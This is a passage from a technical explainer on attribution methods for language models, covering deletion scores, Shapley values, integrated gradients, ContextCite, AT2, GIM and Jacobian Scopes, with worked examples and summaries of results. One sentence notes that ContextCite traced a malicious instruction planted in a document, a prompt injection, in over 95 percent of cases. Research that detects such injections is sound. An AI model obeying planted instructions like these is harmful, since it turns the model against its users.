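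### What it costs

Deletion takes one forward pass for the full text and one for each word, so the six-word running sentence takes seven. The total work grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text requires more passes and each pass takes longer.

Much of this work is repeated. In a model that reads from left to right, the computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so a program can store the results for the words before the deleted one and reuse them. Closing the gap leaves five of the six words in each shortened version of the running sentence, so without reuse the six versions require processing 30 words. With reuse, removing "The" means processing the five words after it, removing "two" the four after it, and so on down to none for "cabinet", since the first pass already included a prediction after "The two keys to the". The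 total is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15, or half as many. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, also put the theoretical saving at about half, but measured a speedup of only 1.6 times.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel saved much more computation by accepting approximate scores. One shortcut is to compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. On questions about Wikipedia passages, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Another shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first and then test sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. Together with reuse, these shortcuts made the computation more than 300 times faster in some cases. They were tested on sentences and paragraphs, so it isn't clear how well they work for single words. Scores from small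 and large models may well identify the same sentence as containing an answer but differ on whether the model relied on "two" or "keys".

Oh and Schuler's method needs only one pass through the model. It splits the logits into a part for each input token and a remainder, then subtracts one token's part and applies softmax again. The split is exact, but it uses the attention weights computed for the full text. Running the model on the shortened text would produce new weights, so the result can differ from an ordinary deletion score.

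Deletion needs less memory than gradient-based methods because it has no backward pass. Deiseroth and colleagues found that their method, AtMan, used about as much memory as a plain forward pass, while a gradient-based method used more than twice as much. AtMan took about ten times as long in their realistic test on images, though running its forward passes in parallel would reduce the time.

### Models without open weights

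Deletion also works on a model available only through an online service, if the user can edit the text and get the probability of a chosen output. AtMan and Value Zeroing can't be used there because they need access to the network's internals. The tutorial *Salience Maps for Text*, for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, recommends LIME for models that don't return gradients. LIME removes or masks words in many combinations and fits a linear model to the results. Deleting one word at a time is simpler and has the same requirements.

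If the service returns only text, the user can estimate the probability by asking for the next word many times and counting how often it is "are". This assumes that the service samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. With 100 samples for each version of the text, the difference between 0.60 and 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the effect of "keys" would probably be visible. The difference between 0.60 and 0.63 is much harder to detect. Even with 1,000 samples for each version, the standard error is about 0.02, so the estimate for "cabinet" could have the wrong sign. The approach also fails for long outputs, since a model rarely produces the same paragraph twice.

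### The argument for deletion and its assumptions

The best argument for deletion is that it is an experiment: someone changes the text, runs the model again and observes the result. If the probability of "are" falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the model's output depended on that change, and any remaining dispute is about how to interpret it. An attention weight or a gradient describes a single run, so inferring what would happen without the word takes a further argument. The deletion score also has a unit with a definite meaning, so a score of 0.41 can be compared across words, texts and models, as long as the method of removal is the same.

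Another advantage of deletion is that the score depends only on what the model computes, not on how it is built. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. It compares deletion with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Setting any one input to zero reduces the output by 24 in both networks, so all three deletion scores are 24.

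The gradients are also the same in both networks, so this is an advantage over relevance propagation and attention weights but not over gradient norms. The advantage applies only when the word is removed from the input. AtMan and Value Zeroing instead change parts of the network that another model computing the same function might not have.

Measuring importance by deletion assumes that the shortened text is a fair input. If the model reacts to a broken sentence rather than to the loss of the word's information, the score correctly measures the effect of deletion but not how much the model relies on that information. For example, "cabinet" would get a high score in "The two keys to the cabinet" because deleting it leaves the phrase incomplete.

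Measuring importance by deletion also assumes that words can be judged one at a time. In You and colleagues' example, removing any one factor loses the whole product, so the three scores add up to 72, three times the output. When words are redundant, the scores can instead be too low. If "two" and "keys" are each enough to indicate the plural, both may score close to zero. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's decision. Finding that set exactly means trying every combination, which is impractical for long texts, so they trained a second network to search for an approximate answer.

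## Importance shared among words that act together

Removing "keys" from the running sentence lowers the probability of "are" from 0.60 to 0.40. Suppose that removing "two" lowers it only to 0.55, because "keys" still marks the plural, and that removing both words lowers it to 0.06 (these figures are invented too):

| Words removed | Probability of "are" | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.55 | 0.09 |
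| "keys" | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| both | 0.06 | 2.30 |

Before rounding, the two single-word deletion scores add up to 0.49 nats, about a fifth of the 2.30 nats for deleting both words together. The single scores are this low because the two words are redundant. A developer who saw only those scores would think that "two" hardly matters and "keys" matters a little, although the model rarely predicts "are" when both are missing.

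Words that have an effect only together cause the opposite error. For example, neither word in "not bad" makes a review positive by itself. Suppose a second model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 when "two" and "keys" are both present and 0.06 when either is missing. Deleting either word, or both, lowers the log-probability of "are" by 2.30 nats. The two single-word scores add up to about 4.6 nats, so they count the same effect twice.

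Gradient norms have a similar weakness, since the gradient at "keys" measures the effect of small changes to that word while "two" stays in place. The alternative is to measure the words' joint effect and divide it among them.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a text, the players are the words, and the winnings are the log-probability they add to the output. Each word's share is the average amount it adds when all the words are removed and then put back one at a time, in every possible order.

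"Two" and "keys" can come back in two orders (the other four words stay in place). If "keys" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.55, which is worth ln(0.55/0.06) = 2.22 nats, and "two" then adds 0.09. If "two" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.40, which is worth 1.90 nats, and "keys" then adds 0.41. The Shapley values are the averages:

"keys": (2.22 + 0.41) / 2 = 1.31

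"two": (0.09 + 1.90) / 2 = 0.99

The two Shapley values add up to 2.30, because adding the words in either order raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.60. "Two" looked negligible with a deletion score of 0.09, but its Shapley value is three quarters that of "keys".

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the general formula for n inputs:

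φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the log-probability of the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The deletion score is the term where S contains all the other words, and in a six-word text that term has a weight of one sixth.

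The values also depend on how v(S) handles the missing words. Günther and colleagues describe two common versions, both of which average the output over possible values of the missing inputs. One weights those values by their probability given the inputs in S, and the other doesn't. The first version can give credit to a word the model doesn't use. If the model used only "keys", "two" would still score above zero, because plural nouns are more probable after "two", which raises the average probability of "are".

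Computing exact Shapley values takes 2⁶ = 64 versions of the text for six words and more than 10¹⁵ for 50 words. SHAP, the best-known method based on these values, therefore usually estimates them from a sample of the versions.

Shapley values add up to the joint effect, but they don't show whether the words depend on each other or are redundant. In the second model, which needs both words, each word has a Shapley value of 1.15. Each word also has a value of 1.15 in a third model, which gives "are" a probability of 0.60 if either word is present and 0.06 otherwise. The deletion scores differ, at 2.30 for each word in the second model and zero in the third. Another way to distinguish the models is to score the interaction by subtracting the joint effect from the sum of the deletion scores. This gives 2.30 for the model that needs both words and −1.81 for the original figures, where the negative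 result indicates redundancy. But a long text contains many possible pairs, and far more larger groups. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier algorithm called SPEX was the first robust one to score interactions among about 1,000 inputs. SPEX relies on most interactions being negligible.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, give a reason to score groups of words. For every set of inputs, they compare the sum of the individual scores with the actual effect of inserting that set, then add up the errors. In the model that needs both words, inserting "two" or "keys" alone has no effect, while inserting both adds 2.30. If the words have scores a and b, the total error is

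|a| + |b| + |2.30 − a − b|

This is at least 2.30 for any a and b. The Shapley values reach that minimum, but so do two scores of zero. Scoring the pair 2.30 and each word zero gives no error. The paper proves lower bounds of this kind for functions in which inputs multiply each other, and the bounds it computed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. It also proves that scoring the right groups of inputs brings the error to zero. The proofs concern networks whose output is itself a sum of contributions, but the same arithmetic limit applies to any scores that people add up.

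### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, divides the joint effect with gradients instead of deletions.

The user first chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of all-zero embeddings. Let x be the embeddings of the real text and x′ those of the baseline. The program then follows a straight line from x′ to x. A fraction t of the way along it, the embeddings are x′ + t(x − x′), so all the words fade in together. At each of m evenly spaced points on the line, the program computes the gradient for every word. It averages each word's gradients and takes the dot product with that word's change from the baseline:

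score of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) × [gᵢ at point 1 + … + gᵢ at point m]

The exact score is the limit as the number of steps increases. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 20 steps, which requires about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the real text. Over a short stretch of the line between them, the output changes by the sum of each word's gradient times its movement. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives q(x) − q(x′). The total is only approximate when the gradients are computed at a finite number of points. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end of the line, so its scores aren't guaranteed to add up to this change.

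A toy example shows what happens to redundant words. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and stand for the plural information in "two" and "keys". If either word is enough, the output could be a + b − ab, which equals 1 whenever a or b is 1. Its gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero in the real sentence, where b = 1. But at four points along the path, with t = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, the gradient is 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the average is 0.5. If the model needs both words, the output could be ab. The two words have equal scores in each case:

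| Score of each word | Either word is enough (a + b − ab) | The model needs both (ab) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the full text | 0 | 1 |
| Deletion | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the correct total of 1 in both cases but, like Shapley values, does not distinguish between them.

The scores depend on the baseline, which is an arbitrary choice. Instead of all-zero embeddings, the user could choose a real text of the same length, such as "The one key to the cabinet". The scores then have a clear purpose, which is to explain why the model treats the two sentences differently. But "cabinet" scores exactly zero because it is the same in both, even though it favors "is". Bilodeau and colleagues compared a baseline with every feature at zero to one with every feature at its minimum. The zero baseline generally gave worse results,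 and the researchers see no way to know the right baseline in advance without knowing the data and the model well.

### Learning scores from random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to find the parts of a document that led a language model to write a particular response.

Their method divides the document into pieces, usually sentences, and deletes each with a probability of one half. It runs the model on what is left and records the probability p of the original response. After repeating this for, say, 32 random versions, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) from which pieces were present. Log-odds can take any value, unlike a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1. Each piece's score is its weight in the linear model.

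The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights in a way that sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits documents in which only a few sentences matter. The number of versions it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, while deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs. The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, but the runs can be done in parallel and reused to explain other parts of the same response.

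Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models and three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 versions, its scores predicted the effects of removing sentences at least as well as gradient norms, attention weights and single deletions did. When a malicious instruction planted in the document had changed the response, that instruction got the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. The linear model was less accurate for single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

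They also expect the linear model to fail when many pieces contain the same information, since the response then changes only once every copy is gone. The running sentence shows a mild case. Fitting a linear model to the log-odds for all four combinations of "two" and "keys", without the LASSO penalty, gives weights of 1.88 for "keys" and 1.28 for "two". It makes these predictions:

| Words kept | Probability of "are" | Linear prediction |
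|---|---|---|
| both | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| "keys" only | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| "two" only | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| neither | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Both words get substantial scores, which is an improvement on single deletions. But the linear model predicts that removing "two" lowers the probability from 0.72 to 0.42, whereas it actually falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a few shortened versions out of the fit and checking the predictions against them.

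The same kind of fit can estimate Shapley values if it gives more weight to versions in which almost everything or almost nothing is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this and found that equal weighting identified more influential sentences, especially with few versions.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that scores words without new deletions for each text. AT2 adds up the attention weights a word receives, with a separate coefficient for each attention head. It learns the coefficients once for each language model by predicting the effects of random deletions. Training on 2,000 texts with 32 deletions each takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. After roughly 2,000 texts, AT2 has used less compute in total, including training,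 than a method that runs 32 passes per text.

AT2 consistently beat gradient norms and did about as well as linear models fitted separately to many deletions from each text. It also beat a plain average of the attention weights, which worked poorly for one of the models. This qualifies the case against attention weights, since they can predict the effects of deletion if someone first works out which heads to rely on. But AT2 still predicts the effect of removing several words by adding up their scores, so it has the same difficulty with redundant words as ContextCite.

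### Compensation inside the attention layer

An attention head can hide the effect of redundant words. Because softmax makes the weights sum to 1, lowering one position's raw score raises the weights on the others. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *GIM*. In their example, a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Removing the first raw score moves all the weight to the second position, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if both raw scores are removed.

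The gradient disappears too. If sⱼ is the weight on position j, cⱼ the effect on the output of each unit of that weight, and c̄ the weighted average of these effects, the gradient with respect to the raw score is

sⱼ × (cⱼ − c̄)

In the example, the average is 1, so the gradient for each of the first two positions is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. A word's embedding can still have a gradient above zero, because it also affects the value that the head passes on. The compensation therefore makes gradient scores too low, but not necessarily zero.

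To test whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues examined seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for heads in which several positions contributed substantially, then removed the two largest raw scores separately and together. Removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the effects at the head itself to exclude compensation by other parts of the model. This is direct evidence about positions inside the network, but only indirect evidence about deleting words from a text, because a position may hold information from several words.

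Their remedy, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways without changing the model's predictions. First, it recomputes the attention weights with a softmax temperature of 2, which makes them more even. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. With the values 1, 1 and 0, the difference cⱼ − c̄ for the first two positions rises from 0.02 to 0.09, so less of the gradient cancels. Second, GIM treats the scaling factor in the normalization layers as a constant, because these layers can compensate for a lost signal by enlarging the rest. Third, it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. This corrects the double counting in the function ab, where gradient times input gives each word the full effect of 1.

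Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient-based methods on six datasets, replacing the top-ranked tokens with spaces and measuring the average fall in the output. These are some of the results for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset (higher is better):

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
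| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

GIM did best in most combinations of model and dataset, but it was often only slightly better than AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation adapted to attention. Edin and colleagues left out deletion methods because of the computation they require. They acknowledge that the higher temperature affects the gradients in other ways, so the improvement may not come from undoing self-repair. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, raising the temperature sometimes made the scores worse.

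How much credit redundant words deserve is partly a philosophical question. Edin and colleagues use Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. They hold both soldiers fully responsible, whereas deletion would give each soldier a score of zero and Shapley values would give each half the credit. But Edin and colleagues give no credit to a component that contributes only after another has been removed. Even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived the shooting in Sarajevo, cancer is not part of the explanation for his actual death.

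By that standard, Shapley values can be unfaithful. Suppose the model gets the plural from "keys" alone and uses "two" only when "keys" is missing. Removing "two" then leaves the probability at 0.60. If the other figures stay the same, "two" has a Shapley value of (0 + 1.90) / 2 = 0.95, although the model didn't use it in the real sentence. A model that used both words at once could produce the same four probabilities, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which words a model used.

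### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues raise a more general objection to methods whose scores have to add up. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

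The theorems concern using the scores to infer how the output would respond to small changes in one input, for example whether it would rise or fall. The main theorem is that no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. A rule's worst-case accuracy on models whose output rises and its worst-case accuracy on models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

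For a model with a single input, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the output is 0 at a baseline of 0, rises to 2 at 0.5, and then falls steadily, passing 1 at the real input of 1. The score is +1, yet increasing the input lowers the output. A model whose output rises steadily, from 0 at the baseline through 1 at the real input, has the same score, but increasing its input raises the output. More generally, a model can have any behavior near the real input together with any score, because its behavior farther away can be chosen to produce that score.

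The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes. It also assumes that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Because the theorem covers the worst case, including models that training might never produce, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. A plain gradient provably works if the change is small enough.

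None of these datasets was text, and words fit the proof's assumptions poorly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or deleted has only two. A weaker version of the problem remains. In the toy example, each word has a Shapley value of 0.5 whether deleting it would change nothing or reduce the output to zero. Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs, some functions have Shapley values that are misleading about the inputs' relative importance. Their proof doesn't show how often trained models compute such functions.

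One possible defense of these methods is that real models may be simpler than the theorems allow. Günther and colleagues, themselves critics of the methods, provide some support for this. They count an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be computing. By this standard, SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees, but not when trees can be any size. Plain gradients are informative for differentiable functions only when gradients and curvature are small, so the problem is not limited to additive scores. These results are for tabular data, but a user of ContextCite can check a related kind of simplicity for a particular text. If the linear model predicts the effects of new random deletions well, the words' effects are close to additive for deletions of that kind.

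Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on as many changed inputs as it takes to find out. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, testing whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes about 20,000. For a text, the question is often narrower. A developer who wants to know whether the model relied on the plural marking in the running sentence can delete "two" and "keys" together, which takes one extra run and gives an answer of 2.30 nats.

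## Which output the score explains

A gradient norm and a deletion score can rank words differently even if both describe the model correctly, because they may explain different outputs. Yin and Neubig give the logit as an example of an output whose gradient can be taken, while Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's deletion scores measure changes in the loss. Differences between two such rankings may therefore come from the choice of output as well as the method.

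### Four possible targets

For the running sentence, the target could be the logit of "are", its loss, the gap between the logits of "are" and "is", or the whole distribution over next tokens. Deletion makes the differences easy to see, because one altered text gives a score for every target. Suppose that a placeholder takes the place of each removed word, and treat all next tokens except "are" and "is" as a single token. With the full text, "are" has a probability of 0.60, "is" 0.15 and the rest 0.25. Removing words has these effects (all invented):

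| Word removed | p(are) | p(is) | Score for the logit of "are" | Score for its loss | Score for "are" against "is" | Score for the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "keys" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| "to" | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "cabinet" | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.01 |

"The" has the highest score for the logit, "to" for the loss, and "keys" for the contrast with "is". Without "to", the gap could hold a verb such as "open", so "are" and "is" both become half as probable. The ratio between them stays at 4, so "to" helps the model predict a verb but not choose its number.

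The last column is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p(v) is the probability of token v before the removal and p′(v) its probability afterwards,

KL = sum over v of p(v) × ln [ p(v) / p′(v) ]

The logarithm is the deletion score of token v, so the KL divergence is the average deletion score over all possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. For "keys" it is 0.60 × 0.41 + 0.15 × (−0.98) + 0.25 × 0.22, or about 0.15. The KL divergence can't be negative, so it doesn't show that "cabinet" makes "are" less likely.

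In the table, "The" raises every logit by 2. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e², so no probability changes, and "The" has a nonzero logit score but a loss score of zero. In a real model, adding one fixed vector to every column of the matrix that produces the logits shifts every logit by the same amount, which depends on the text. Two models can therefore assign the same probabilities to every text and still have different logit scores. Someone who only cares about what the model predicts has a good reason not to use the logit alone.

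### The gradient of the loss

The gradients of the loss and the logit are closely related. Let z_v be the logit of token v and p_v its probability, and let y be the chosen token, with probability p. Taking minus the logarithm of the softmax gives

loss = −z_y + ln [ sum over v of exp(z_v) ]

Differentiating the second term divides each exponential by the total, which gives that token's probability. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to a word's embedding,

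∇loss = −∇z_y + sum over v of p_v ∇z_v

The sum includes the chosen token itself, with weight p. Moving that part into the first term leaves weights that add up to 1 − p, and dividing them by 1 − p turns the rest of the sum into an average:

∇loss = −(1 − p) × [ ∇z_y − average of ∇z_v over all other tokens ]

This average weights each other token in proportion to its probability, so "is" has a weight of 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. The loss therefore already contrasts "are" with all its alternatives at once. If a word raises all logits equally, the two terms in the brackets cancel.

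Subtracting the average gradient of the other logits can change how the words rank. In the example with two-dimensional embeddings, the gradient of the logit of "are" was (0.6, 0) at "keys" and (0.3, 0.4) at "cabinet", so "keys" had the higher L2 norm. If the average gradient of the other logits is (0.5, 0) at "keys" and (−0.1, 0.1) at "cabinet" (also invented), the difference in the brackets is (0.1, 0) at "keys" and (0.4, 0.3) at "cabinet". The norms are then 0.1 and 0.5, so "cabinet" ranks first.

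The factor 1 − p is the same for every input word, so it doesn't affect the ranking within one prediction, but it matters when a developer adds up scores over a long output. The factor is 0.40 for a token with a probability of 0.60 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. If the brackets have equal norms, one token of the first kind counts as much as forty of the second. The scores for a fluent paragraph will then mostly reflect the few words the model was unsure about. Deletion scores are less affected, since removing a word that lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.50 still gives a score of 0.68 nats.

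If the target is the probability itself, the gradient is the bracketed term multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.60 but about 0.01 at both 0.99 and 0.01. The gradient of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the bracketed term alone. ContextCite's linear model also predicts the log-odds, and they seem the better target for gradient scores that will be added up.

### Contrasting two words

An average over all alternatives still combines the evidence for several choices. Predicting "are" involves choosing the verb, the present tense and the plural, and different words may support each choice. Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing". When the score compares "barking" with a single alternative,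 called the foil, it shows that "dog" favors "barking" over "crying" and "stop" favors "barking" over "walking".

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already used foils to explain text classifiers. Yin and Neubig adapted three scores for language models. Their contrastive gradient norm is

‖∇(z_are − z_is)‖₁

and their contrastive deletion score is the fall in the output for "are" minus the fall in the output for "is". With log-probabilities as the output, "keys" scores 0.41 − (−0.98) = 1.39. Logits give the same result, because both words have the same softmax denominator.

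For the gradient norm, the subtraction of the two gradients has to come before the norm. If the gradient at "keys" is (0.6, 0) for "are" and (−0.6, 0) for "is", both norms are 0.6 and their difference is zero. But the norm of the difference is 1.2, because a small change at "keys" moves the two logits in opposite directions.

Yin and Neubig tested the scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two models with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other, almost identical, is not. For each type of pair, a rule picked out the word that decides the matter, such as the subject for the number of a verb. The researchers then measured how high each score ranked that word, using the mean reciprocal rank: a word in first place counts 1, in second place 1/2, in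 third place 1/3, and so on. These are some of the results for GPT-2:

| Grammatical test | Random scores | Gradient norm | Gradient norm with foil | Deletion | Deletion with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun ("Katherine can't help herself") | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Verb after a distracting noun ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
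| Noun after "this" or "these" | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Foils helped on average, and for most methods they helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction. In the last row, where the deciding word comes directly before the prediction, foils made both scores worse. Scores without a foil are often high at that position anyway, so they may do well here for the wrong reason. The improvement is small in the second row, which is closest to the running sentence. Because the test uses a grammar rule to identify the deciding word, it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

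A separate study tested whether the explanations help people predict GPT-2's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses, and the word with the higher probability was the correct one in half of the cases.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
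| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Deletion | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Deletion with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised the accuracy of the students' guesses by about 1.5 percentage points, which was only just significant (p = 0.050). For deletion, the share of explanations that the students rated useful rose by 18 points, far more than their accuracy did. The study provides no evidence about gradient norms.

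Similar foils tend to give similar explanations, so the exact choice may matter less than it seems. Yin and Neubig computed gradient scores for common words, each against 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils by their explanations. When the target was the plural verb "go", one group was mostly singular verbs such as "looks", "needs" and "makes". When the target was "he", female pronouns formed a group. So a developer who wants to know why a model chose a plural verb could probably use any of several singular verbs as the foil.

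In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) extended the grammatical test to more models and longer sentences. They left out two of Yin and Neubig's sets because many sentences began like "Many people have", where both "many" and "people" mark the plural. The running sentence has the same problem with "two" and "keys".

In one example from Ferrando and colleagues, GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2 percent and "have" 0.1 percent after "A report about the Impressionists". The contrastive gradient norm, gradient times input and deletion disagreed with each other, and none of them pointed to "report", but Ferrando and colleagues' own method, ALTI-Logit, did. ALTI-Logit splits the gap between the two logits into the amounts that attention adds at each layer, then traces those amounts back to the input words.

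The results for sentences with a distracting noun were similar. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for the gradient norm, 0.58 for deletion, 0.51 for random scores and 0.48 for gradient times input. But the gradient norm scored higher than ALTI-Logit, 0.72 to 0.51, when the verb determined whether an animate noun should follow.

Yin and Neubig had reported 0.63 for gradient times input on the same type of sentence with a GPT-2 model of the same size, well above Ferrando and colleagues' 0.48. Implementation details can apparently matter as much as the choice of method. The three older scores also differ from one another when they use the same foil, so sharing a foil removes only one of the reasons scores diverge.

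### Explaining the whole distribution

Some predictions have no obvious foil. A phrase could have several translations, and a model may spread its probability over their first words. Liu and colleagues therefore propose scores that don't require a target token.

Let h be the vector at the final position after the last layer. Each token's logit is the dot product of h with that token's column in the output matrix. Liu and colleagues choose a direction u, compute the gradient of u·h with respect to each word's embedding, and take its L2 norm, which measures how far a small change at the word can move h in that direction. This takes one backward pass for any u. They call the resulting scores Jacobian Scopes, and the three versions differ only in the direction:

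- Semantic Scope uses the column of the target token. Then u·h is the target's logit, so the score is the ordinary gradient norm.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to h alters the distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of h itself, so it measures how strongly a word affects the length of h.

A more obvious way to explain the whole distribution would be to take the gradient of the KL divergence between the original distribution and the one after a small change. But this gradient is always zero. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the original input is its minimum, where the slope is zero. The individual probabilities do change to first order, but they always add up to 1, so their changes cancel:

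∇KL = −sum over v of p_v ∇(ln p_v) = −sum over v of ∇p_v = 0

The KL divergence therefore grows with the square of a small change. To second order, it is half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. For example, raising only the logit of "are" by 0.1 gives ½ × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.1², or 0.0012 nats, and raising it by 0.2 gives four times as much. Raising every logit by the same amount gives a variance of zero.

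Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a step of fixed length in h produces the largest variance. The program can compute this direction from the output matrix and the probabilities, without another pass through the network. In Llama 3.2 1B, it accounted for about 37 percent of the distribution's total sensitivity on average, and the top ten directions for about 65 percent. Adding directions, up to 256, improved the results only marginally, and each one requires another backward pass.

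Temperature Scope measures how much a word affects the model's confidence through the length of h. Doubling the length of h doubles every logit, so the gap between the logits for "are" and "is" would grow from 1.39 to 2.77, and "are" would be 16 times as probable as "is" instead of 4 times. If the direction of h stays the same, a longer h makes the distribution more concentrated. A word can also affect confidence by changing the direction of h, but the score doesn't measure that effect. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope mainly for continuing series of numbers, where the model's predictions form a bell curve around a likely value.

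### The test of Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues ran a deletion-curve test on six models and two datasets, with 1,000 passages from each. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which requires information from much earlier in the text. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation after reading the German original. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros and combined the resulting falls in the correct word's log-probability into one number. Without the minus signs, so that higher is better, the results were:

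| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, stories | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, translation | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, stories | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
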